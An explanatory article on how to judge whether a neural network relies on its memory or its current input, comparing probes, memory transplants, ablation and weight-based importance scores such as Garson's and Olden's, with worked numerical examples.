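# How to tell whether a neural network relies on its memory or its current input: attention weights, learned weights and interventions

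## What it means for a network to rely on memory or on its current input

Many neural networks process a sequence, such as the words of a text or the frames from a robot's camera, one step at a time. At each step, the network computes its output from its current input, which arrives at that step, and its memory, which it carries over from earlier steps. Sometimes only one of the two can supply the answer. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) describes a robot that lifts a block from one of two trays and must later return it to the same tray. When the robot has to choose, both trays are empty. The camera image, the position of the arm and the instruction are the same whichever tray the block came from, so the robot can identify the right tray only from memory.

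Most cases are harder to judge, because memory and the current input both hold useful information and a correct output doesn't show which one produced it. To understand the strategy an agent (a network that chooses actions) has learned, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, start by asking what roles observations and memory play in its decisions. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, ask what each of two memory systems inside one language model carries. The question also comes up in research on the brain. Le (2019), in *Memory and attention in deep learning*, reviews accounts of working memory in which a stimulus leaves a passing trace in a network of neurons, like ripples from an object thrown into water.

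### How networks store the past

The older design keeps a recurrent state, a list of numbers of fixed length, and updates it at every step:

$$h_t = f(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current input at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the state from the previous step, and $h_t$ is the new state. $W_x$ and $W_h$ are matrices of learned weights. Each entry of $W_x$ multiplies one number of the input when the network computes one number of the new state, and each entry of $W_h$ does the same for one number of the previous state. The vector $b$ is a learned constant offset. The function $f$ makes the result nonlinear; a common choice is tanh, which maps any number to the range −1 to 1. Another matrix turns $h_t$ into the output, for instance a probability for every possible next word.

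The network applies the same matrices at every step, starting from an initial state $h_0$. It can use information from earlier steps only through $h_{t-1}$, because no other term in the equation contains that information. Gated cells such as the long short-term memory (LSTM) also control how much of the old state is kept, but they still use only the previous state and the current input.

Attention does not squeeze the past into one vector. The network keeps a vector for each earlier step and computes a weighted sum of them when it needs one. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped recurrence altogether and built the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, around this operation. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, write out the steps. Let $e$ be the vector for the current token (a word or piece of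 a word) and $e_1, \dots, e_T$ the vectors for the tokens in its context. Then:

$$q = W_q e + b_q, \qquad k_t = W_k e_t + b_k, \qquad v_t = W_v e_t + b_v$$

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_t / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q^\top k_u / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$$

The query $q$ comes from the current token and the keys $k_t$ come from the context. The product $q^\top k_t$ scores how relevant token $t$ is to the current one. Vectors with more entries tend to produce larger scores, so the network divides each score by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the query. The softmax then exponentiates each scaled score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive attention weights $\alpha_t$ that add up to 1. The network uses these weights to mix the value vectors $v_t$, which hold the content. If two tokens have scaled scores of 2 and 0,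 their attention weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 0.88 of the first value vector plus 0.12 of the second.

In a model that writes text from left to right, the context includes both the earlier tokens and the current one. The memory is the keys and values of the earlier tokens, which engineers call the KV cache. Attention takes a single weighted sum over this memory and the current input. Researchers disagree about whether the total attention weight on earlier tokens measures the share of the output that comes from memory.

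### Learned weights and attention weights

The word "weight" now has two meanings, and confusing them causes trouble in this literature. Training fixes the learned weights, which are the entries of $W_x$, $W_h$, $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$, and they then stay the same for every input. The network computes attention weights anew for each text it processes. Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode lists the matrices as parameters, while the attention weight $\alpha_t$ appears only in the calculation.

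Researchers use "weight-based" for analyses of both attention weights and learned weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, use "weight-based analysis" to mean reading attention weights. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use the term for decomposing the learned weights of a simplified kind of layer without running any input through it. From those weights alone, they recovered the rule one image classifier used to label handwritten digits. Reading attention weights describes one run of the network, while decomposing learned weights describes what all runs have in common. When comparing memory with input, the relevant kind of weight-based score is a measure of importance computed from learned weights alone.

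### Present, influential, needed

The claim that a network relies on its memory can mean three things, some of which can be true while others are false. It can mean that the memory contains the relevant information, that changing the memory changes the output, or that the network needs the memory to do its task well.

To test whether a property is present in a network's internal state, researchers train a probe, a small separate classifier, to recover it from that state. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable, but the network may not use it, because a state can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation reads (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) describes networks, some of them recurrent, that were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every main verb in the training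 sentences was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from the recurrent networks with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The probe's accuracy was almost the same for networks trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses. Much of the tense information seems to have come from ready-made word vectors, since starting those vectors from random values cut the accuracy to between 61 and 63% in a related comparison.

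A network can also contain exactly the information a task requires without that information determining its answer. In one setting in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer with 73.9% accuracy on trials where the model had given a wrong one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows with a toy example how this can happen. Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the network's final state equal $Z$. Suppose the network gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of $Z - 2$. The second score is then −2 or −1, so the network always chooses answer 0. Changing the state from 0 to 1 changes the second score but not the choice, so whether the state affects the output depends on whether "output" means the scores or the chosen answer.

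Afendulev and colleagues found a case of this in hybrid language models, which have two memories, a recurrent state and an attention KV cache. They gave a model an instruction such as "Answer only in French" and then reset one of the memories. With only the KV cache left, the model could name the requested language when asked, but it answered ordinary English questions in English and followed the instruction only about 1% of the time. With only the recurrent state left, it kept 70 to 80% of its normal accuracy at answering in the right language. The cached instruction therefore affected what the model said about the requested language but had little effect on which language it answered in.

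The direct test of influence is to change the memory and hold the current input fixed. One way is a transplant, which replaces one run's memory with another's. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) tested a hybrid model that had to look up an entry in a small dictionary. The experimenters ran two prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the recurrent state of one block of layers from the first run into the second, and let the second run process its own last token. Retrieval switched to the first prompt's entry in 99% of cases. When they instead swapped the block's current input at the last token and left the recurrent state alone, retrieval never switched. This is strong evidence that, for this task, the block's influence on retrieval came from its memory rather than its current input at the last token.

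A network's input can influence its behaviour without being needed for good performance. Danesh and colleagues studied a recurrent network that played the video game Pong and reached the maximum score of 21. They converted it into a finite-state machine, a diagram of discrete states and the transitions between them, and found one point where its behaviour depended on the screen. At the start of each round, the network entered one of three loops according to a minute difference in the ball's position between even and odd rounds. They deleted all the branches but one, and the score stayed at 21. They compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is odd or even. The games in this study were deterministic, so a fixed series of moves can win them. In a lunar landing task with random variation, the same pruning left 184 decision points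 in one version of the network and 230 in another, so the observations plainly mattered there.

A network's memory can also influence its action without being used correctly. Zhang and colleagues tested 64 pairs of histories in the tray task. Exchanging the robot's memory changed its action in all 64 pairs, but the robot chose the right tray every time in only 20 of them.

### Gradient importance, leave-one-out and ablation

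Researchers usually judge a proposed measure of reliance by comparing it with a few older ones. One is gradient importance, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compute it for each word as the size of the derivative of the prediction with respect to the number that encodes the word. They hold the attention weights fixed, which leaves out any effect the word has by shifting attention. A derivative can also miss the effect of removing an input entirely. If the total input to a tanh unit is 3, the output is 0.995 and the slope is about 0.01, so the input looks unimportant even though removing it would reduce the output to 0.

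Leave-one-out removes one input, reruns the network and compares the two predictions, so it doesn't need slopes. Jain and Wallace measure the difference as half the sum of the absolute changes in the output probabilities. If removing a word moves a two-way prediction from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the word scores 0.3. In a recurrent network, removing an early word alters every later state, so its score includes whatever effect it had through memory. The method's weakness is that when two words carry the same information, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero. Jain and Wallace say that neither slopes nor leave-one-out is enough to interpret a network, but it is clear what each one measures.

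Ablation removes or blanks a part of the network or its input and measures what changes, often the score on a whole task, so it is the most direct test of whether the network needs that part. *MetaState* (2026) reports setting the previous state to zero at every step in two language models with an added memory. LLaDA dropped well below its level without any added memory, losing 15.9 points on a set of school mathematics problems, while Dream barely changed. The effect of ablation also depends on the task. In *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026), removing the attention layers of the hybrid model Qwen3.5 did more damage to answering questions by retrieval, while removing the recurrent layers did more damage to predicting ordinary text.

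Some of the damage may come from the reset itself. Afendulev and colleagues note that resetting one memory while keeping the other produces a combination unlike those the model normally works with. Transplanting a memory from one real run into another is less open to this objection, though the two memories can still be inconsistent with each other.

### Why the question is partly ill-posed

"Memory or input" sounds like a choice between two separate things, and it is not quite that. Put the recurrent update inside itself:

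$$h_t = f\big(W_x x_t + W_h f(W_x x_{t-1} + W_h h_{t-2} + b) + b\big)$$

Traced back to the first step, the memory contains only the initial state and processed past inputs. *Before the Choice* (2026) makes the same point about deterministic language models, whose hidden states contain only information that was in the complete input. The distinction between memory and current input is therefore about whether inputs are past or present, and how the past ones reach the network.

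The equation also shows that $h_t$ is already computed partly from $x_t$. A probe that finds an object in $h_t$ may therefore be detecting information from the current frame, and blanking $h_t$ removes both the memory and the current input. A fair comparison has to separate the two before the update, using $h_{t-1}$ for the memory and $x_t$ for the current input. Attention has a similar problem, because in most of Jain and Wallace's networks the attention weights apply to recurrent states, so the vector at each position already mixes a word with its neighbours.

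Even when the line between memory and current input is drawn in the right place, both sides may hold the same information. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Present but Not Remembered*, examined networks that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. In the smallest network, a probe could account for up to 39.8% of the variation in the previous frame, but at most 1.9% remained once they subtracted what the current frame already predicted. The previous frame's influence on the robot's action rose significantly only when they blacked out the current frame entirely, not when they blurred it or hid part of it. When both frames are intact and contain nearly the same information, there may be no fact about which one the network relies on beyond what happens when one is removed.

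Those facts differ between networks. A second design in the same study held just as little information unique to the past, yet its actions depended on the previous frame in normal conditions and depended on it less when the current frame was black. Liao and Cao tested only for information about the previous frame that a linear probe can recover, so they could have missed a more abstract record, such as how far the task has progressed.

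## Scoring inputs by the size of the learned weights

Removing an input or exchanging a memory requires running the network again, often many times. A weight-based score avoids this by using only the learned weights to estimate how strongly each input connects to the output. The best-known scores come from ecology and hydrology, where researchers trained small networks to predict things like fish numbers from habitat measurements and wanted to know which measurements mattered.

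Those networks had no memory, but one step of a recurrent network has the same structure, with the memory $h_{t-1}$ and the current input $x_t$ as the inputs and the entries of $h_t$ as the hidden units. We can therefore use a formula for comparing two measurements of a river to compare memory with current input.

### Three scores for one small network

Take a network whose memory and current input are single numbers, $h$ and $x$. Both feed two hidden units, A and B. The memory has a weight of 3 to each unit, while the input has a weight of 1 to A and −1 to B. The output weights are 1 for A and −1 for B:

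$$A = f(3h + x), \qquad B = f(3h - x), \qquad y = A - B$$

The simplest score uses only the weights that leave each input. Özesmi, Özesmi and Tan, in *Methodological Issues in Building, Training, and Testing Artificial Neural Networks*, define the "relevance" of an input as the sum of its squared weights divided by the same sum for all inputs. Here the squared weights sum to 9 + 9 = 18 for the memory and 1 + 1 = 2 for the input, so the memory's relevance is 90%. In a recurrent network, this amounts to comparing the squared norms of $W_h$ and $W_x$, which are the sums of their squared entries. The score ignores how the network uses the hidden units afterwards.

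In 1991, G. David Garson proposed a score that follows each path through to the output. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, set it out step by step. Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $j$, and $v_j$ the weight from that unit to the output. Multiply the two weights along each path and drop the sign. Within each hidden unit, divide each product by the total for that unit, which gives every input a share. Then average an input's shares over all $J$ hidden units:

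$$G_i = \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{|w_{ij} v_j|}{\sum_k |w_{kj} v_j|}$$

In unit A, the products are 3 for the memory and 1 for the input, so the shares are 75% and 25%. Unit B gives the same shares if we ignore the signs. Garson's score is therefore 75% for the memory and 25% for the current input.

Each output weight $v_j$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of its fraction, so it cancels, and every hidden unit counts equally however little it affects the output. Suppose the network had one more hidden unit, fed only by the memory, with an output weight of 0.001. The output would hardly change, but Garson's score for memory would rise from 75% to 83%.

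The connection weight score, which Olden and Jackson proposed in 2002, keeps the signs and skips the division. It simply adds up the products along all of an input's paths:

$$C_i = \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_{ij} v_j$$

For the memory, this gives 3 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = 0. For the input, it gives 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. The three scores thus give very different accounts of the same network:

| Score | Memory | Current input |
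|---|---|---|
| Squared weights | 90% | 10% |
| Garson's score | 75% | 25% |
| Signed score | 0 | 2 |

### Cancellation and gating

The function $f$ determines which of them is right. If the hidden units are linear, so that $f$ returns its argument unchanged, the output is $(3h + x) - (3h - x) = 2x$. The memory cancels out, and the signed score is exactly right. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* (Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke, 2020) points out that this holds for any network with one hidden layer of linear units. Multiplying the network's two weight matrices turns it into an ordinary linear regression, and the signed scores are the regression coefficients.

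Garson's score fails here because it doesn't account for cancellation, a fault that Kingston and colleagues also describe. When an input raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another, the opposing effects should reduce the input's importance, but Garson's score takes their absolute values and adds them together.

Even a correct coefficient in a linear model describes only a variable's effect in general. The variable's contribution to one prediction is the coefficient times the variable's current value, as Koenen and Wright (2023) explain in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*. A memory with a large coefficient therefore contributes nothing at a step where its value is zero.

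Now let the hidden units be ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. Hold the current input at 0.5 and vary the memory:

| Memory $h$ | Unit A | Unit B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The memory now acts as a gate. When it is 1, the output is twice the input, and when it is −1, the input has no effect. The signed score for memory is still 0, so anyone relying on it would conclude that the memory did nothing. Engineers design gated cells such as the LSTM to control their inputs in this way, so a measure of memory should detect it.

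Garson's 75% is no better founded, since the formula gives the same figure for the linear network, where memory has no effect. The linear and ReLU networks have identical weights, so any formula that uses only the weights must give the same result for both and be wrong about at least one.

The formulas also leave out the learned offset that each hidden unit adds to its total, so all three scores stay the same whatever the offsets are. If $h$ and $x$ stay between −1 and 1 and both ReLU units have an offset of 10, their totals are always positive, so the network behaves like the linear one and the memory is irrelevant. With an offset of −10, the totals are always negative, so the output is always 0 and neither the memory nor the input matters.

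Kingston and colleagues suggest looking for interactions without adding everything up. By their rule, two inputs interact if they enter the same hidden unit with weights of opposite sign. Unit B meets this condition, with a weight of 3 from the memory and −1 from the input. But it has the same weights in the linear network, where the two inputs do not interact. Opposite signs suggest there may be a gate, and checking this requires knowing how the units respond. Inspecting paths one at a time also works only for small networks. Özesmi and colleagues recommend drawing each weight as a line whose thickness shows its size, but they find that diagrams with 20 or more variables are too complicated to give any insight.

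Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, object that Garson's score and the signed score use only connection weights, whereas the derivative of the output also depends on each unit's response and the input values. With $x$ at 0.5, the derivative with respect to memory is 0 when $h$ is 1, 3 when $h$ is 0, and 0 when $h$ is −1. The zero at $h = 1$ is still misleading, because blanking the memory there would halve the output. Pizarroso and colleagues acknowledge that derivatives need data and take longer to compute.

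### Deeper networks and longer memories

Garson devised his score for networks with one hidden layer. The signed score extends to any number of hidden layers, as described in R Documentation's *Variable importance using connection weights*, the manual page for a widely available implementation. For a network with weight matrices $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$, the scores are the entries of the product $W_3 W_2 W_1$. Each entry is calculated by multiplying the weights along each path from one input to one output, then adding the results.

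The same extension lets the score reach back in time. A recurrent network that has run for several steps is a deep network in which every layer uses the same weights. If $W_y$ is the matrix that produces the output, the signed score for the input received $k$ steps ago is:

$$C_k = W_y W_h^k W_x$$

Suppose all three matrices are single numbers, with $W_x = 1$, $W_h = 0.5$ and $W_y = 2$. The current input scores 2, the previous one 1, the one before that 0.5, and so on. The scores of all past inputs add up to 2, the same as the score of the current input. But if we treat memory as one quantity, the previous state $h_{t-1}$, its score is $W_y W_h = 1$, half that of the current input.

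Both calculations are correct for a linear network. They differ because the state accumulates past inputs. If the input is always 1, the state settles at 2, and multiplying the score of 1 by this state gives the missing contribution. A weight on memory therefore means little unless we know the typical size of the memory it multiplies. Özesmi and colleagues deal with this for ordinary inputs by standardizing each one to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before training. A recurrent state is harder to standardize because the network produces its values as it runs, and rescaling the weights can change the size of those values without changing the network's output.

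In a network with tanh units, errors also build up along the path. Each unit multiplies a small change by its slope, which is at most 1. If ten units in a row each have a slope of 0.5, they shrink the effect of an old input about a thousandfold, but the product of the weights does not include this shrinkage.

In real networks the memory is a vector, so the signed score gives a separate number for each entry of the state, some positive and some negative. A researcher who wants a single figure for memory has to choose how to combine them. Adding the signed numbers lets unrelated entries cancel, while adding their absolute values brings back the problem with Garson's score. R Documentation also warns that the scores can be compared only within one model. A higher memory score in one network than in another is therefore not evidence that the first relies more on its memory.

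### Tests on data with known answers

In 2003, the ecologists Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared eight methods on a real ecological data set to help settle which score to use. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, objected that nobody knew the true importance of the variables in those data. The comparison could show where the methods disagreed, but not which was accurate.

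Olden and colleagues therefore simulated data with relationships they had set themselves, and compared each method's ranking of the variables by importance with the true ranking. The signed score's rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ones, against 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. It was the only method that consistently ranked all the variables correctly, while the others identified the first few or none. Garson's score, the one ecologists used most, did worst. Olden had co-proposed the signed score two years earlier, but its lead over the other methods is too large for that to be much of a worry.

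The experiment established less than it first appears to, because the simulation determines which variables matter in the data, and a trained network may use different ones. Suppose the correct output is twice the current input, and the memory holds an exact copy of that input. One network could compute its output from the input alone and another from the memory alone, both with perfect accuracy. A faithful score should give opposite results for these two networks. But the two variables are equally informative in the data, so comparing the scores with the data would make both results look like errors.

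A network can also fail to use information that matters. Song and Li (2019), in *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks*, simulated a task with two classes and 784 inputs, of which only 64 were informative. The classes differed in the variance of those 64 inputs but not in their mean. The first network they trained was wrong 49% of the time, close to guessing. Their procedure repeatedly discarded the inputs with the lowest importance scores and retrained the network, and it kept only 23 of the 64 relevant inputs on average. Song and Li explain that the first network performed too poorly for its importance scores to be accurate. But a low score for a relevant input may still have been faithful to the network, which may not have learned to use that input.

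A simulation can fix the true importance of a variable that exists before training, but not that of the recurrent state, which holds the network's memory. That state does not exist until the network produces it, and two networks trained on the same data may store different things there.

Later work also casts doubt on the signed score's lead. In *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007) replaced the values of one input at a time with random ones and measured how much worse a trained network's predictions became. On simulated data with linear, nonlinear and overlapping relationships, their method recovered the true order of importance in every data set and did as well as the signed score or better. They were testing their own method, and they too judged it against the order of importance in the data. But randomising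 an input does measure how the network's predictions depend on it, and it requires no assumptions about the network's design, so it would work equally well on a recurrent state.

### Scores for past values

Networks that forecast a series from a window of its past values come closer to the question of memory, since the older values play a similar part. Kingston and colleagues generated a series in which each value depended on three earlier ones plus random noise:

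$$x_t = 0.3x_{t-1} - 0.6x_{t-4} - 0.5x_{t-9} + \varepsilon_t$$

They compared a network that received only those three past values, and had no hidden units, with one that received the last 15 values and had two hidden units. The signed scores for the most important values were:

| Past value | True coefficient | Network with 3 past values | Network with 15 past values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step back | 0.3 | 0.315 | 0.871 |
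| 4 steps back | −0.6 | −0.680 | −1.344 |
| 9 steps back | −0.5 | −0.555 | −0.987 |
| 12 steps back | 0 | not included | 3.498 |
| 13 steps back | 0 | not included | 3.530 |
| Prediction error | | 0.544 | 0.542 |

In the larger network, the two highest scores belong to values that have no direct effect on the series. Its prediction error was still slightly lower than the smaller network's, and when Kingston and colleagues plotted the outputs of both networks, the lines almost coincided. They conclude that the larger network had learned the wrong relationship, and that the scores revealed this but the prediction error did not.

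The near-identical outputs suggest another explanation, which is that the large weights probably led into a hidden unit that was already on the flat part of its response curve and passed on very little of any change in the old values. If so, the scores misrepresented the network as well as the data. Had the larger network's output moved by 3.5 for every unit of change in the value from 12 steps back, it could hardly have matched the predictions of a network that never received that value. Varying the two old values and watching the output would have distinguished these explanations.

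Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes (2021), in *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks*, applied both scores to real data, the weekly radon level in an underground laboratory in Spain. Their best network, which they trained ten times, used 55 ReLU units to forecast the next week's level from those of the previous 12 weeks. The latest week had the highest value on both scores, but the signed score fell more steeply for older weeks.

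The network's behaviour fits what the scores agree on. Its forecasts looked like the actual series shifted by one week, as if it mostly repeated the latest value. Repeating that value gave an error of 11.42, while the network's error was 10.51, so the older weeks probably helped a little. This is only a weak reason to prefer the steeper decline, because Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes did not test the trained network without the older weeks.

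### Retraining and the randomisation test

A score from one network may be an accident of the random weights that its training started from. Different starting weights can lead to different final weights that predict about equally well. Özesmi and colleagues train every design at least five times because the starting weights alone change its accuracy.

Mendez and colleagues measured how much the scores vary. Their network distinguished 43 patients with stomach cancer from 40 healthy people by the levels of 52 substances in their urine. They retrained it on 100 random samples of the data and calculated a range for each substance's signed score. The range excluded zero for 25 substances but included it for the other 27, so even the direction of those 27 effects was uncertain. A range for Garson's score is harder to interpret, because the score is never negative and has no natural cut-off between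 inputs that matter and inputs that do not. Mendez and colleagues used the average score as the cut-off, but they admit that this has no statistical justification and recommend the signed score instead.

They also found that the signed scores correlated at 0.85 with the coefficients of a standard linear method, and took this as evidence that the scores were valid. But the network was barely more accurate than the linear method on new data (0.90 against 0.89, where 1 is perfect). It may have been behaving almost linearly, and the signed score should work in that case.

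The randomisation test, which Olden and Jackson introduced along with their score, asks whether a score is larger than chance would produce. Kingston and colleagues used a version with these steps:

1. Train the network on the real data and record the signed score of each input.
2. Shuffle the target values, so that they no longer have any relationship with the inputs.
3. Train a new network on the shuffled data and record its scores.
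4. Repeat the shuffling and training many times.
5. Treat an input as significant if its real score exceeds 95% of its scores from the shuffled data.

The scores from the shuffled data form a null distribution, the range of scores to expect when there is no real relationship in the data. Kingston and colleagues then removed the inputs and hidden units that failed the test and repeated the process. On their simulated series, they started with 15 past values and five hidden units. Only the three correct past values and no hidden units remained after four rounds with one training method and after seven with another. The first round removed none of the 12 irrelevant values, and the network it left was the one with the two spurious scores near 3.5.

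A significant result shows that training gave an input larger weights than it would have if there had been nothing to learn. It does not show that the input has a large effect, or that the score measures the effect correctly. In the two-unit network, for example, the memory has a signed score of 0, which is in the middle of any reasonable null distribution. The test would find the memory insignificant, and a researcher following the procedure would remove it, even though with ReLU units the memory can switch the input's effect on and off.

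The other obstacle is that training many networks on shuffled targets usually takes too much computation, according to Song and Li. They instead train a single network on the real inputs together with artificial inputs that carry no information. The scores of the artificial inputs provide a reference for how irrelevant inputs score in that network. The procedure uses an importance score that works for networks of any depth. In their simplest simulation, it kept about 62 of 64 relevant inputs and about 7 irrelevant ones.

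### Why Garson's score is still in use

Researchers still publish results based on Garson's score more than twenty years after Olden and colleagues ranked it last. Hu, Song and Peng (2026), in *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality*, say its key advantage is that it works directly on a trained network, with no additional training. The score also produces percentages that add up to 100, which are easy to chart, but readers can easily misread them.

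Kiasadr, Sajjadi and Baghayeri (2025), in *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols*, printed all the connection weights of their networks, so readers can check the importance scores. Their sensor measures two similar pollutants, 2-nitrophenol and 4-nitrophenol, whose electrical signals overlap. One network estimates the amount of 2-nitrophenol from the peak currents of both. They reported an importance of 59% for the 2-nitrophenol current and 41% for the 4-nitrophenol current, but applying Garson's formula to the printed weights gives 50% each. For the network that estimates 4-nitrophenol, the same calculation reproduces the published figures of 36% and 64%.

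The signed scores for the 2-nitrophenol network are 2.81 for its own current and 0.51 for the other. All four paths from its own current are positive, while three of the four from the other current are negative and cancel most of the fourth. The same weights therefore give an even split or a ratio of more than five to one, depending on the formula. Blanking one current at a time and measuring the change in the estimates would be a better guide than either formula.

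Hu and colleagues used a far larger data set, 10,885 questionnaires from the Chinese city of Wuhan. Their network predicted people's happiness from their ratings of 54 aspects of city life, grouped into eight categories. The health and comfort category had a Garson score of 25.6%, and safety had 17.7%. Hu and colleagues write that these two categories explain 43% of the model's variance, but 43% is their share of the weight, which can differ from their share of the variance. In the linear version of the two-unit network, for example, memory has a Garson score of 75% but explains none of the variation in the output.

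Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes print a version of Garson's formula that contains no output weights. This matters less than it might seem, because the output weights cancel in the usual formula. Versions may differ partly because the source is hard to find. They note that Garson's original article is not available and refer readers to later papers for the details.

A bigger problem is that the ranking of the categories largely follows the number of questions in each. Health and comfort has 13 of the 54 questions, or 24%, and safety has nine, or 17%. Their scores are only slightly higher than those proportions. The appearance of the city comes near the bottom with 7.1%, but it has only three questions, and its average score per question is the highest of the eight categories.

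The same distortion can affect comparisons between memory and current input. If a recurrent network has a state of 500 numbers and an input of 10, and all its weights are the same size, the state receives 98% of Garson's score and 98% of the squared weights only because it has more entries.

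## Why learned weights do not settle how information flows

Averaging would correct for the number of entries in a state, but not for the fact that two networks can behave identically and have different learned weights. A score based on those weights may therefore differ between the networks even though they use their memory in the same way. On an online forum run by the software company SAS, a user called rboire proposed measuring an input's contribution by adding up the absolute values of its first-layer weights and dividing by the total for all inputs. Wendy Czika of SAS replied that completely different sets of weights can produce the same model, and linked to *How to measure importance of inputs?*, an early statement of such objections by Warren Sarle, also of SAS.

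### Rescaling a unit or a memory

If the total input to a ReLU unit is multiplied by a positive constant $a$, its output grows by the same factor. Dividing its outgoing weight $v$ by $a$ then cancels the change:

$$\frac{v}{a}\, f\big(a(w_h h + w_x x + b)\big) = v\, f(w_h h + w_x x + b)$$

Suppose a network has two ReLU units, one receiving only the memory and the other only the current input, and every weight equals 1. If relevance is measured by squared first-layer weights, each source gets 50%. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the output the same for every possible input, but raises the memory's relevance to 99%.

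This change does not affect scores computed over whole paths. The signed score multiplies the incoming weight by the outgoing one, so the factors of 10 cancel. Garson's score also stays the same, because all the weights into a unit grow by the same factor and their shares do not change.

In a recurrent network the hidden units are themselves the memory, so rescaling them changes the size of the numbers that the next step receives. Suppose all the units are ReLUs and we make every state $a$ times larger. The following changes leave the output as it was:

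$$W_x \to a W_x, \qquad b \to a b, \qquad W_h \to W_h, \qquad W_y \to W_y / a, \qquad h_0 \to a h_0$$

$W_h$ stays the same because its input and output are enlarged by the same factor. If $W_x$ and $W_h$ start with equal norms and $a$ is 10, the memory's relevance falls from 50% to 1%. Other values of $a$ can give any percentage between 0 and 100, so comparing the norms doesn't show how much such a network relies on its memory.

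The signed score for an input received $k$ steps ago, $W_y W_h^k W_x$, is again unchanged. But the score for the previous state as a whole, $W_y W_h$, falls by a factor of 10 because it multiplies a state that is 10 times larger.

Garson's score can also mislead when the memory changes scale. In the two-unit example from the previous section, the memory has a weight of 3 to each hidden unit, and the current input has weights of 1 and −1. If a linear unit produces the memory, we can scale the weights into that unit so that the stored value $h$ becomes 100 times larger, then reduce the memory's outgoing weights from 3 to 0.03. Each hidden unit receives exactly what it did before, since 0.03 × 100$h$ = 3$h$. But Garson's share for memory falls from 75% to 0.03/1.03, or about 3%, and memory's share of the squared weights falls from 90% to about 0.1%.

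This problem affects networks with tanh units less. Tanh flattens out, so multiplying its input by 10 doesn't multiply its output by 10, and no change to the outgoing weight can exactly compensate. Comparing norms is therefore not arbitrary in these networks, though it may still give the wrong answer for other reasons.

In attention, multiplying every key by 10 and dividing every query by 10 leaves all the attention weights unchanged, so you can't tell from the norm of $W_k$ alone how strongly a model draws on earlier tokens. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead studies the product $W_q^\top W_k$, which this rescaling does not affect.

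### Large weights on signals that hardly vary

Multiplying each weight by the typical variation of the signal it carries corrects for the rescaling, since a memory 100 times larger also varies 100 times as much. But measuring that variation requires running the network on data, so the score no longer depends on the weights alone.

An input with a large weight can have little effect on how much the output varies if the input itself barely varies. Suppose the output is $y = 10h + x$, where the memory $h$ and the current input $x$ are independent and uniformly distributed, $h$ from 0.49 to 0.51 and $x$ from −1 to 1. The memory has 91% of the total weight but accounts for only about 1% of the variance in the output.

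Setting the memory to zero would still lower the output by about 5, because the memory adds a nearly constant amount, which a learned offset could add instead. Replacing the memory with its average value of 0.5 would change the output by almost nothing. Whether this network needs its memory therefore depends on what replaces it.

Trained recurrent networks show a similar gap between the size of the weights and their effect. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 100 tanh units on two tasks. In one, the network had to add up one of two noisy signals over time and report whether its average was positive or negative, which requires memory. In the other, it had to produce a sine wave at a requested frequency.

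They split the recurrent matrix $W_h$ into 100 directions, ordered by how much of the matrix's total squared weight each one accounts for, and rebuilt the matrix using only the largest. In one example network for each task, restoring the original performance took 88 directions for one and 86 for the other, even counting an error of up to four times the original as restored. Adding directions also didn't improve performance steadily. One network handled a certain kind of trial correctly with 60 directions but chose the wrong answer with 61.

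Krause and colleagues then selected directions by their effect. They removed a direction from $W_h$ at many of the states a network passes through during the task and measured how far the next state moved. On average, 15 directions chosen this way were enough for the first task and 29 for the second. When they measured the effects at random states instead, the directions they found worked much worse. Which weights matter therefore depends on the states the network reaches, and finding these states requires running it.

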